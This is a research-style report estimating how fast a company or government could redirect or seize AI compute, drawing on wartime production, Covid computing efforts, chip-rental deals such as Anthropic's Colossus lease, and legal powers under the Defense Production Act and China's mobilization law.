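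The Army awarded the first contract in November 2022, and the plant opened in May 2024. It missed eight deadlines and cost $533 million without producing a single usable shell. General Dynamics disputes ProPublica's account, but the inspector general also found that the plant had made no acceptable parts. For a similar sum, General Motors had delivered 30,000 ventilators. The Army saved some time on the decision but then lost more than three years trying to make unfamiliar equipment work. An AI developer that seized or bought whatever chips were available could similarly lose time trying to make unfamiliar hardware work.

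Ukraine's own drone production went much better. In December 2023, President Volodymyr Zelensky first pledged a million drones a year and met skepticism. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that by July 2026 he put output at 10 million a year and was aiming for 20 million. If Ukraine met the first pledge in 2024, production has since grown by at most about threefold a year. Zelensky has a wartime incentive to present the numbers favorably, but even half that output would be impressive. Small drones don't need a special factory. Denain and Rivière note that production began in artisans' workshops, and the motors, cameras and propellers resemble parts that suppliers already make for civilian buyers.

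### Why some products surged and others stalled

*Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) compares how the output of four American missiles changed between 2022 and 2024. The Army manages all four, and the United States sent all four to Ukraine. Each also received emergency money quickly, so the comparison helps separate the effect of preparation from the effect of the money.

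The Army had not bought a Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, in 18 years. It placed an order within 20 days of receiving funds in May 2022, and officials first thought production could resume in 2023. But suppliers no longer made some of the parts, so engineers had to redesign them, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. The expected delivery date slipped to mid-2026 at the earliest. Production of the Javelin, an anti-tank missile whose production line had barely stayed open, rose by only 14%, although its manufacturer had hoped to double output.

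The two missiles that the Army had been buying steadily did better. Output of GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket, rose by 40%. The Army and foreign customers had bought more than 26,000 of them between 2017 and 2021, and during those years the program stocked up on a critical chip and added a second supplier of rocket motors. Production of the PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor for the Patriot air defense system, more than doubled. The PAC-3 MSE is the most advanced of the four missiles, so simplicity can't explain why these two did better.

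Loidolt concludes that buying before the crisis explains the surges better than anything the government did afterward. Four missiles that he did not choose at random cannot settle the matter, and an army tends to keep buying the weapons it expects to need. Still, the failure to restart Stinger production quickly is hard to explain any other way. The PAC-3 case also shows how easy it is to give a crisis too much credit. The missile's maker began expanding its factory in 2019 and planned before the invasion to reach 500 missiles a year, and it reached 550. Most of the doubling would probably have happened without the war, just as most of next year's growth in AI compute would happen without a mobilization.

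Spare capacity helps, but most weapons have little of it. Cancian and colleagues calculated that factories would need an average of 13.8 years to replace the American inventory of a major weapon at normal rates, and 8.4 years at the highest rates existing plants could sustain. Weapons with civilian counterparts, such as trucks, were quicker to replace. Loidolt cites a 1982 Pentagon exercise that found a six-month surge would barely increase output, because specialized equipment and parts with long lead times would limit it. A later study of 35 munitions found that 98% of the critical parts made by lower-level suppliers had only one source.

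A single buyer with a clear goal matters too. After the 1973 oil crisis, the US government spent $7 billion a year (in 2008 dollars) on energy research from 1975 to 1980. This equaled Apollo's yearly average, yet few people count the program as a comparable success. The Congressional Research Service points out that the program had several goals, which sometimes conflicted, and that private customers had to want the results. The government was its own customer for the atomic bomb and the moon landing. But a single buyer must also be able to plan. In November 2026, Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon still had no overall plan connecting munitions production and funding to what its forces require (Peck 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

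AI chips are more like the PAC-3 than like drones. The designs are finished and the factories are already expanding, which would give a mobilization a strong start. But much of the work depends on specialized parts from a few suppliers with little spare capacity, so it might be hard to speed up production much further.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked, so a list of famous mobilizations will make the next one look faster and more certain to succeed than it is likely to be. Official accounts show the same selection bias on a smaller scale. In September 2024 the Pentagon published a list of arms whose production had risen, including Javelin, GMLRS and the PAC-3. Production of those three rose by an average of about 51%. Adding Stinger, whose production did not increase, lowers the average to 39%.

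The Ukraine-era cases, by contrast, probably understate what an all-out effort could do. The Army spent about $1.3 billion a year on shells, which as a share of the economy was roughly a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak. An American government that feared losing a war would have spent far more and might have forced civilian forges to make shell bodies. The shell program is still good evidence about specialized bottlenecks.

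The time a program appears to take can vary by years depending on the dates and definitions used. The atomic bomb took six years counting from 1939, but two years and seven months counting from final approval. A late starting date leaves out the time spent deciding, which makes a program look faster. Apollo's spending peaked three years before the first Moon landing, so measuring to peak spending would also understate the delay by three years. An output peak can mislead in the opposite direction, since General Motors stopped making ventilators when the order ended, not when it ran out of capacity.

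The 0.8% peak for Apollo covers all of NASA, including science and satellites, and Apollo alone was about half of that. The Congressional Research Service gives 1946, after the war was over, as the Manhattan Project's peak year of funding, but its own percentages suggest an earlier year. It puts peak funding at 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP, which implies that the government was spending about 40% of GDP. That was true in 1944 and 1945 but not in 1946.

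The state of the industry before the shock matters more than any of this. Tank production in 1940 was close to nothing, the shell plants had run at a low, steady rate for years, and the car plants of April 2020 were empty. AI chip production, by contrast, was already growing fast before any mobilization. Applying the old multipliers to that rate would assume the same slack and overstate what a mobilization could add to new production. Writing about robots, Denain and Rivière say they can't tell whether such cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic, because a huge new market could also draw in more money than any past emergency. AI chips have already attracted much of that money.

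Factory conversions are a fair guide to how fast an actor could build new compute, but they make reassigning existing chips look far slower than it needs to be. A car plant needed new tools before it could make weapons, whereas a chip can switch from ranking advertisements to training a model the same day if the software is ready. The way AI companies already run their data centers is better evidence of how fast existing chips could be reassigned.

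## How quickly could a company move existing chips to one effort?

A company can give the chips it controls new work within a day. Anthropic did this in 2025 at Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centers in three US states. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Claude ran there on a million Trainium2 chips, about 660,000 H100e. Anthropic used most of the chips for inference. In the evening it switched some of these to training, which it paused during the day when customers sent more requests.

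A mobilization would make this switch permanent and apply it to far more chips. The switch would still be quick, but losing revenue and getting scattered, mismatched chips to work together are harder problems.

### From serving customers to research

The company first has to reduce the demand on its chips. It can lower usage limits, slow its answers, close free accounts or turn customers away, and most of these steps only require changing settings. Anthropic doubled the main limits for paying users of its coding tool on the day it announced the change in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, and it could halve them just as quickly.

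Engineers then let the remaining requests finish, load the research software and copy over the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A paused training run can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. With a common training method, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second could copy it in about 19 minutes. Twenty trillion tokens of training text, at four bytes each, would take less than two hours. A 10-petabyte video collection would take more than nine days, so a company that planned ahead would keep copies at several sites.

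The gain depends on how much of the fleet already does research:

R&D multiplier = new R&D share ÷ old R&D share

If OpenAI had raised the share of its compute used for R&D from 50% to 90% at the end of 2025, its R&D compute would have grown by a multiplier of 1.8 (90% ÷ 50%), from about 870,000 H100e to 1.57 million. Its inference capacity would have fallen by four fifths. Revenue might have fallen by less, because OpenAI could have dropped free users first and kept the customers who paid the most per unit of compute. Even after this shift, OpenAI's research would have had only 10–13% of the world's operating compute.

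Anthropic would gain less by moving chips to R&D. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. If R&D took two thirds, raising that share to 90% would multiply R&D compute by only 1.35.

That gain would be very expensive. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If less than a third of that spending served customers, each dollar spent serving them brought in more than six dollars of revenue. Anthropic would also still owe its suppliers. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $70.7 billion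 for the 12 months after September 2026. A developer that cut off its customers could continue only as long as it had cash or investors willing to fund it.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta can draw on chips that do other work and on profits from other businesses. Epoch AI estimates that Google had the equivalent of about 3.4 million H100 chips in operation at the end of 2025, split evenly between its cloud business and everything else. DeepMind's work, including running its finished models, used about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total (with a 90% interval of 32% to 67%).

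The table shows what each company could have gained at the end of 2025. The figures for Google and Meta are upper limits because they assume every chip in the category moves.

| Conversion | H100e before | H100e after | Multiplier | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI raises R&D from 50% to 90% | 0.87 million | 1.57 million | 1.8 | Four fifths of its inference capacity |
| Google gives DeepMind all its non-cloud AI compute | 1.58 million | 2.3 million | 1.5 | AI for advertising, maps, translation and other products |
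| Google also takes all its cloud compute | 1.58 million | 3.4 million | 2.2 | The above, plus its AI cloud customers |
| Meta gives its AI lab all its AI compute | 1.0 million | 1.8 million | 1.8 | AI that ranks posts and advertisements |

OpenAI's row counts only R&D compute. The other rows also include the compute that runs the labs' finished models for users, so Google and Meta could free more compute for research by cutting off those users too.

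Only Google could have reached about a quarter of the world's operating compute with its own chips. But it would have had to stop nearly everything else it did with AI and cut off Anthropic, which was both a customer and a competitor.

Meta's recent history shows how a determined company shifts compute in ordinary times. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes the ranking systems. It then changed course, hired leading researchers at great expense and promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Yet Epoch AI's median estimate of the lab's share of Meta's own compute rose only from 45% at the end of 2024 to just over 50% a year later. The true shift may have been larger, because both estimates are little better than informed guesses. Meta's fleet also roughly tripled in 2025, so it could favor the lab by sending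 it more of the new chips, without taking any away from the advertising systems.

Commercial incentives can also discourage a company from moving its chips to one effort. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from renting out AI compute, while its owner, Elon Musk, sidelines internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. A company in this position would have to give up its largest source of income before it could mobilize its own chips.

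### Making the chips useful

Different kinds of chips need different software, most importantly different kernels, the small programs that carry out an AI model's basic calculations on a particular chip. A kernel written for Nvidia's chips won't run on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, notes that Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium with its own inference software and kernels it wrote for that chip.

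Anthropic is probably the developer best prepared to take over a mixed set of chips. Its software assigns work to Trainium, TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD across several cloud companies. Forlini reports that this software took "years of significant investment to build". A developer that had used only Nvidia chips might not need years, because it could start with a few models and use AI coding tools to do much of the rewriting. But it probably couldn't use a rival's TPUs well in the first week. If an actor had only weeks to mobilize, its existing software may matter more than the chips it could obtain.

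Networks are the other obstacle. A large training run splits one model and its data among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step. *Agora* (2026) reports that this requires hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in the same server and tens between servers in the same data center. The usual training methods also assume identical chips and a stable set of machines under one operator. Compute gathered from several companies would probably violate all of these assumptions. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) adds that firewalls and incompatible software make it harder to link machines at different institutions.

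Slow chips can slow down a whole run. Suppose a tenth of the chips are half as fast as the rest and every chip gets the same amount of work. The fast chips wait for the slow ones at each step, so the run takes twice as long as it would if every chip were fast. The company would do better to leave the slow chips out. Engineers can avoid most of this loss by giving slow chips less work, if their software supports it.

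SpaceX ran into both problems with Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the company tried to connect the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. Network delays, aging equipment and a mixture of Nvidia chip generations made the site a poor fit for SpaceX's own models. The distance was probably not the main difficulty, because light crosses 10 miles of optical fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Better equipment might have solved the problem, but SpaceX decided that renting out the site was worth more than fixing it.

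#### Work that can run on scattered chips

Much useful work does not need fast links between sites. A copy of a finished model may need only a few chips or one rack, and it rarely has to exchange data with other copies. A company could therefore run many thousands of copies as AI researchers across dozens of sites, even with a different kind of chip at each. It could also use scattered sites to generate training data with models and to run experiments that each fit in one building. Experiments took most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, so scattered chips could have handled a large part of its research.

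The exception is a single training run too large for any one site. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, but it had uniform TPUs and its own fast network between the sites. Researchers have recently tried to do the same over weaker connections. In one approach, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. The company Prime Intellect used it in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s. The chips spent 96% of their time computing when all were in the United States and 83% when spread over three continents. Those losses are small, but Colossus 1 has about 2,000 times as many chips. The percentages also don't count any learning lost by combining results less often.

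Later work has not closed the gap in scale. *GeoPipe* (2025) tested its method on 64 Huawei chips in three data centers. *HybridEP* (2025) studied models made of many specialized parts, only some of which are active at a time. In simulations with more than 1,000 data centers, its method ran up to 1.45 times as fast as the standard one. The standard method performs poorly over slow links, and the comparison does not show how much slower the run was than it would have been at a single site.

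*ScaleAcross* (2026) points out that a common networking method for AI clusters does not naturally extend over long distances, and that delays between regions can slow training considerably. In *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (August 2026), Shah and Blier still called training in one place the "gold standard". They proposed having the network itself copy and add up results along the way, and modeled this on a network linking nine cities. Their caution is more convincing because both work for the foundation behind that network and so have an interest in showing that distant sites can work together.

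The largest developers may well have private results much better than these. The public evidence suggests that an actor that suddenly gained control of a hundred data centers could use most of them for inference and experiments within days or weeks, provided its software ran on their chips. It could not count on combining them into one giant training run that quickly.

### Past cases of computing moved in a hurry

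In 2020 two groups redirected large amounts of computing to research on Covid-19. The first was Folding@home, a project that uses volunteers' home computers to simulate how proteins move. It had about 30,000 active users on February 27, when it asked for help with the new coronavirus. By late March its combined speed had passed 10¹⁸ operations per second, and by mid-April it had reached about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, roughly equal to 36,000 H100s at similar numerical precision. More than a million devices took part. For part of March, many volunteers' computers sat idle because the project's servers could not prepare and send out work quickly enough.

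The second was the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which the White House announced on March 22, 2020. Government laboratories, universities and technology companies offered time on 16 supercomputers with a combined speed of about 330 petaFLOP per second. The consortium later grew to more than 40 members and about 600 petaFLOP per second. It started quickly because members kept their machines and gave approved projects a place in the queue. Each project ran on the system that suited it, and researchers never used the supercomputers as one machine.

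Both cases suggest that scattered compute can be redirected within weeks when the work divides easily. Participation was also voluntary, and the volunteers gave up little. Home computers were often idle, and a supercomputer center could delay other research for a few months without going out of business. An AI company would give up much more, because it would lose its income.

In 2021, Bitcoin miners in China had to physically move their machines to keep operating. Miners run specialized computers that compete to add entries to the currency's shared ledger. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had about 46% of the world's mining capacity in April 2021. The government called for a crackdown in May, provinces shut mines down in June, and China's recorded share was zero in July. The speed of the global network fell by about half between mid-May and early July and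 did not return to its May level until December.

The American share of mining rose from 17% in April to 35% in August as miners moved machines abroad and switched on new ones. China's share was back at about a fifth by September, apparently because some miners had kept operating in secret. The shutdown took weeks, and replacing the lost capacity elsewhere took about half a year. AI servers would probably take longer to move because they need far more cooling and faster networks than mining machines, so an actor in a hurry would leave the chips where they are and send them new work.

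### Renting another company's chips

Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 is the best recent example of how quickly a large block of compute can move from one company to another. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would get the whole site "within the month". The site held more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 300,000 H100e. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies later told American regulators. By June the deal also covered part of Colossus 2, which brought the total to about 325,000 chips. Anthropic paid less than the full price of $1.25 billion a month in May and June, while the capacity came online.

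Almost everything favored a quick transfer of Colossus 1 from SpaceX to Anthropic. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Ji (2026), in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, notes that Anthropic's main services had recently been available only about 99.1% of the time, equivalent to almost 80 hours of downtime a year. The site was complete, and SpaceX was struggling to use it. Anthropic already had software for Nvidia chips. It wanted the capacity to serve customers and did not need to link Colossus 1 closely to its other sites, so the network problems that made the site unattractive to SpaceX hardly mattered.

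The first transfer involved less than 2% of the world's operating compute, and the parties have since expanded the deal. Under the October terms, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which it expects in December. The first large block took about a month, and the full amount will have taken about seven months if that schedule holds.

#### What Anthropic paid

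By a rough calculation, Anthropic seems to have paid at least one and a half times the market price. The June agreement added about 105,000 chips to the 220,000 at Colossus 1. If the added chips were Blackwells worth about 2.5 H100e each, Anthropic was renting around 570,000 H100e for $1.25 billion a month, or about $3 per H100e-hour. SemiAnalysis surveys from August 2025, cited by Epoch AI, give $1.30 to $1.60 for three-year rentals. Epoch AI estimates that prices rose about 30% in early 2026, which would bring the range to roughly $1.70 to $2.10. Part of the premium was probably for the right to leave early, which most long contracts do not include.

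At first, either company could cancel with 90 days' notice after three months. Under the October terms, neither can give notice until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*, a Chinese report on the deal, recounts Musk saying that SpaceX might have to take the compute back if supplies became extremely tight. With 90 days' notice, SpaceX could recover the compute under the first agreement by about April 2027. A developer that depends on rented chips can therefore lose them almost as quickly as it got them.

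Other deals have taken longer to start or last longer. According to the same report, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026, about four months after news of the deal. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI developer Reflection AI will pay $150 million a month through 2029. SpaceX says its contracts typically last three years. Anthropic's compute agreements across all its suppliers run from one to 20 years.

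Chips are also not always ready when a contract is signed. In late 2025 Meta agreed to rent $14.2 billion worth of compute from CoreWeave through 2031. Epoch AI calculates from CoreWeave's revenue that in early 2026 Meta was using at most about a third of the capacity it had agreed to rent. Colossus 1 was faster because its chips were already running.

### Why a company cannot simply outbid everyone

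Money is the first limit. A quarter of the world's operating compute will be about 10 million H100e at the end of 2026. Renting that much at $1.70 to $2.10 per H100e-hour would cost $150 billion to $180 billion a year. At the price Anthropic paid for Colossus, it would cost about $265 billion a year, more than five times the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The cost could be even higher, because such a large buyer would push prices up. Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic probably explains much of this year's 30% price increase, and those two companies were buying only part of the market.

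Most chips would already be taken, even for a company with enough money. The largest owners need chips for their own products and have promised much of the rest to customers for years ahead. A buyer could pay those customers to give up their contracts, but any rival developers among them would have little reason to accept if they thought they were in a decisive race. Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's.

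An owner, unlike a renter, controls the buildings and the machines, so it could shut a customer out within hours and argue about compensation later. This would break the contract and frighten other customers, and a court might order the owner to restore service. No hyperscaler would do it for ordinary commercial reasons, but one that expected to win a race within months might consider the damages affordable.

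Buying the company that owns the chips would avoid the time limits of rental contracts, but the buyer would normally have to honor existing commitments to customers. It would also take longer, because American law generally makes the parties to a large merger wait at least 30 days, and a full antitrust investigation often lasts about a year. SpaceX bought xAI earlier in 2026, but Musk controlled both companies. A hostile bid for a hyperscaler would cost far more than its chips are worth, because the buyer would also have to pay for the rest of the business.

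## How quickly could a government take control of private compute?

A company that wants more chips has to pay for them and persuade their owners to give them up, but a government can order the owners to serve it first. It can also protect them from lawsuits by the customers they drop. The US government has the most to gain from such orders, because 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States. The Chinese government has broader powers over its companies, but only about 10% of the world's compute is in China.

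American officials could issue the first orders within days. It is less certain how much compute those orders could redirect, because the main law behind them is the Defense Production Act of 1950, and no president has used it to redirect cloud computing on a large scale.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act early in the Korean War. Its most commonly used power lets the president put defense orders ahead of all others. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this "queue-jumping" and notes that agencies regularly use it for defense purchases, including software and computer services.

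The process starts when an agency places an order with a priority rating. Most rated orders carry the ordinary rating, DO, and a few top programs carry DX, which outranks it. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It can refuse on only a few grounds, such as that it doesn't sell the item or the buyer won't meet its usual terms. It must then delay other work as needed and put the same rating on its own orders to suppliers. If the Pentagon placed a DX order with OpenAI, OpenAI would pass the rating on to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for the compute it needed to fill the order, and their other customers would have to wait.

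Willful refusal to comply with an order is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Act also protects companies from damages for breaking other contracts to comply. A cloud company might face a ruinous lawsuit if it cut off a rival developer on its own initiative, but not if it did so under a valid order.

A stronger power lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as national defense requires. During the Korean War, officials used it to split aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. For AI, the president could tell every large cloud company to reserve a fixed part of its capacity for one project, much as the Controlled Materials Plan divided up metals in 1943. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government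 can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). These conditions would not be hard to meet for AI chips, which are already in short supply.

The government's power to allocate resources under the Defense Production Act (DPA) is largely untested in court because presidents have barely used it since the Korean War. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, argues in CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* that this power is better suited to emergencies.

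The Act also provides for voluntary agreements between companies. Antitrust law would normally discourage Google, Microsoft and Amazon from deciding together which of their data centers to give to a joint project. An approved agreement would give them a defense against antitrust claims. But approval takes time. The agreement to coordinate medical supplies for the pandemic took effect on August 17, 2020, almost five months after President Trump delegated his authority over such agreements on March 27.

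President Trump used similar language in a June 11, 2026 memorandum on munitions, finding that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). The Defense Production Act requires this finding before officials can start arranging voluntary agreements. A similar memorandum about compute would take little time to write.

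### Is the Act in force, and does it cover the cloud?

The Act is in force until December 11, 2026. A stopgap budget law moved the expiry date from September 30 (Congressional Record, 2026). Both houses passed the law by wide margins, and the president signed it (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*).

Congress usually renews the Act, but not always on time. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, one for ten months in 1990–91 and another in autumn 2025. A House bill, which a committee approved 41–0 in April, would extend the Act to 2031 but limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit might not slow a mobilization much, because a president can declare a national emergency by signing a declaration.

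The government would still have legal tools if the Defense Production Act lapsed. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists the sections on voluntary agreements and on protection from damages among those that never expire. President George H. W. Bush relied on older laws for military orders during the Gulf War, which fell within the act's first lapse. One of them, part of the Selective Service Act, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses such an order. Congress wrote it for factories that make goods for the armed forces, and it is doubtful that it covers a data center.

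The Defense Production Act almost certainly covers cloud computing. It applies to services and facilities as well as materials, and it defines facilities to include buildings and the services connected with their use. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that a president could use the Act to buy GPUs for a public cloud ahead of other customers. Cloud companies already rent out chips on standard terms, so they would struggle to claim that the government was demanding a product they did not sell.

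The Defense Production Act does not let the government take ownership of a data center. Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property expire in 1953. The Act also does not let the government set prices, and it does not clearly allow the government to make a company create something new.

A rated order is also a purchase, so someone has to pay for it. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for its work under the Act in the 2027 budget year. At recent market prices of $1.70 to $2.10 per H100e-hour, that would be enough to rent 1.7 to 2 million H100e for a year, or only 4–5% of the world's operating compute. The Pentagon wants to spend the money on munitions, minerals and chemicals, however, and the stopgap law bars it from using its regular funds to start new projects before December 11. A large national project would therefore need new money from Congress, unless the government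 directed capacity to a private developer that could pay for it.

### The steel seizure and the duty to pay

On April 8, 1952, with a steel strike hours away and American troops fighting in Korea, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. He did so without clear authority from Congress. A federal judge ruled against him three weeks later, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills while the case continued. The Supreme Court ended the seizure on June 2 by 6 votes to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

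The Court held that a president cannot take private property without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Defense Production Act still allowed the president to requisition property at the time, but Truman had not used that power. His lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

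An order to allocate cloud capacity would have fairly strong support under Jackson's test, because the Act expressly mentions allocating services and facilities. Seizing the data centers would have much less support, because Congress once granted a power of that kind and then let it lapse. The Supreme Court has also become more skeptical of sweeping claims of power based on vague laws, and Rozenshtein points to its recent decision against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs as an example.

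Truman lost in court, but the government held the steel mills for 55 days. A president who expected to lose could still gain weeks of control, which might be valuable in a close race, though courts can sometimes block an order within days. The steel companies' managers kept running the mills throughout the seizure. A government that seized a data center would probably depend on the owner's engineers too, because they have the passwords and know how the systems work.

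The Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes. This affects cost more than speed, because owners normally sue for the money afterward. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government cover some of a coal company's losses from a wartime seizure that lasted about five months. Courts usually award the market value of what the government took, so seizing chips would eventually cost about as much as renting them.

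### The threat to Anthropic in 2026

Officials threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, according to several news organizations. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the threat came at a meeting on February 24 between Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without the company's contractual bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and it gave Anthropic three days to agree.

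The administration never issued the order. By Friday it had apparently dropped the idea, Lawfare reported, and had instead labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned its products across the government. Some experts told the Associated Press that using the Act in this way would have been unprecedented (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

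The dispute concerned the terms for using a finished model, so it is weak evidence about whether courts would let the government redirect chips. The government would have a stronger case for compute, because Amazon rents out chips every day, whereas Anthropic could argue that it did not offer anyone an unrestricted Claude. Rozenshtein expects that a company that received an order it considered illegal would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block it. The company might therefore start redirecting chips before a judge ruled.

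The administration has since used the Act aggressively elsewhere. The Roosevelt Institute (2026) describes an order to restart a California oil pipeline over the objections of state regulators, who had kept it closed since a 2015 spill. The Justice Department had issued an opinion supporting such an order days earlier. Lawyers could prepare a similar opinion on data centers well before a crisis.

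### The voluntary route

So far the US government has mostly asked AI companies to cooperate. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

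Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined a White House meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Their commitments cover frontier AI systems, the most capable models.

The accord gives the government no right to use or direct anyone's compute. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules, although Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Even a binding version would cover safety practices rather than control of compute. The companies that Open Magazine names at the meeting don't include Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which together owned about a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

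Other arrangements come somewhat closer. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A separate voluntary framework, which supports an executive order of June 2, gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, objected that the White House had kept the framework confidential. Priority access to finished models doesn't give the government control of the chips used to train new ones, but these deals do give officials existing contracts and contacts at the companies, which could save weeks if they later wanted to buy far more.

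Companies may also cooperate voluntarily because they know the government could compel them. Baker has observed that a government can get a result just by having a legal power, without using it. A company that expected an allocation order might well offer a large block of chips first, on terms it could help write.

### China's powers and its small share

China's National Defense Mobilization Law, in effect since 2010, lets officials require companies and individuals to hand over equipment and facilities once the state has ordered a full or partial mobilization. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides whether to mobilize. The state must afterward return what it can and compensate owners for direct losses. A 2020 revision of a related defense law widened the grounds for mobilization to include threats to China's "development interests", a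 phrase broad enough to cover a technology race.

Beijing could probably take control without a formal mobilization, which would alert its rivals. The state owns China's three big telephone companies, which all have large cloud businesses. Private technology companies have Communist Party committees, and state investors hold small stakes with special rights in some companies' subsidiaries. A private instruction from regulators is often enough. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market debut of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, they told major technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

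The government is also trying to link the country's data centers. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program, launched in 2022, set up eight national hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap energy. A 2025 plan from the industry ministry called for common standards by 2026 and a basic nationwide connection among public computing centers by 2028. These links would make it easier to find idle chips and send them work, but the software and network problems that companies face would still prevent a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips in distant provinces from working as one training cluster.

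China's larger problem is that it has little compute. If Beijing took every AI chip in the country in a day, it would have about 10% of the world's stock, or roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is less than the 5 million or so that Google alone owned, though possibly more than any single developer was using. Chinese leaders have a reason to act early, since a small stock does more when one project gets all of it. But they could reach a quarter of the world's compute only if the stock outside China stopped growing.

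#### Chips in other countries

About 18% of the compute added since 2022 is outside the United States and China. American companies own much of it, and Washington could order them to switch those chips to new work, which engineers can do remotely. The host country could object. It controls the building, the power supply and the local staff, and it may have its own emergency laws. If it feared being left out of a decisive technology, it might cut the power or seize the machines.

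Chips that foreign companies own are even harder to take control of. An American order does not bind a Gulf or European cloud company with no business in the United States, although Washington could threaten to cut off its future supply of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies rent roughly one million H100e abroad. Beijing could tell these companies what to run, but the chips' owners could end the service. The safest estimate for the first weeks of a government mobilization counts only domestic compute and treats foreign sites as a possible addition.

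### Forecasts of a national AI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) its top recommendation. AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. The commission wanted long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a DX rating for the supplies they needed. Critics said the commission had offered little evidence that China was running such a program. Two years later, the US government has chosen voluntary commitments instead.

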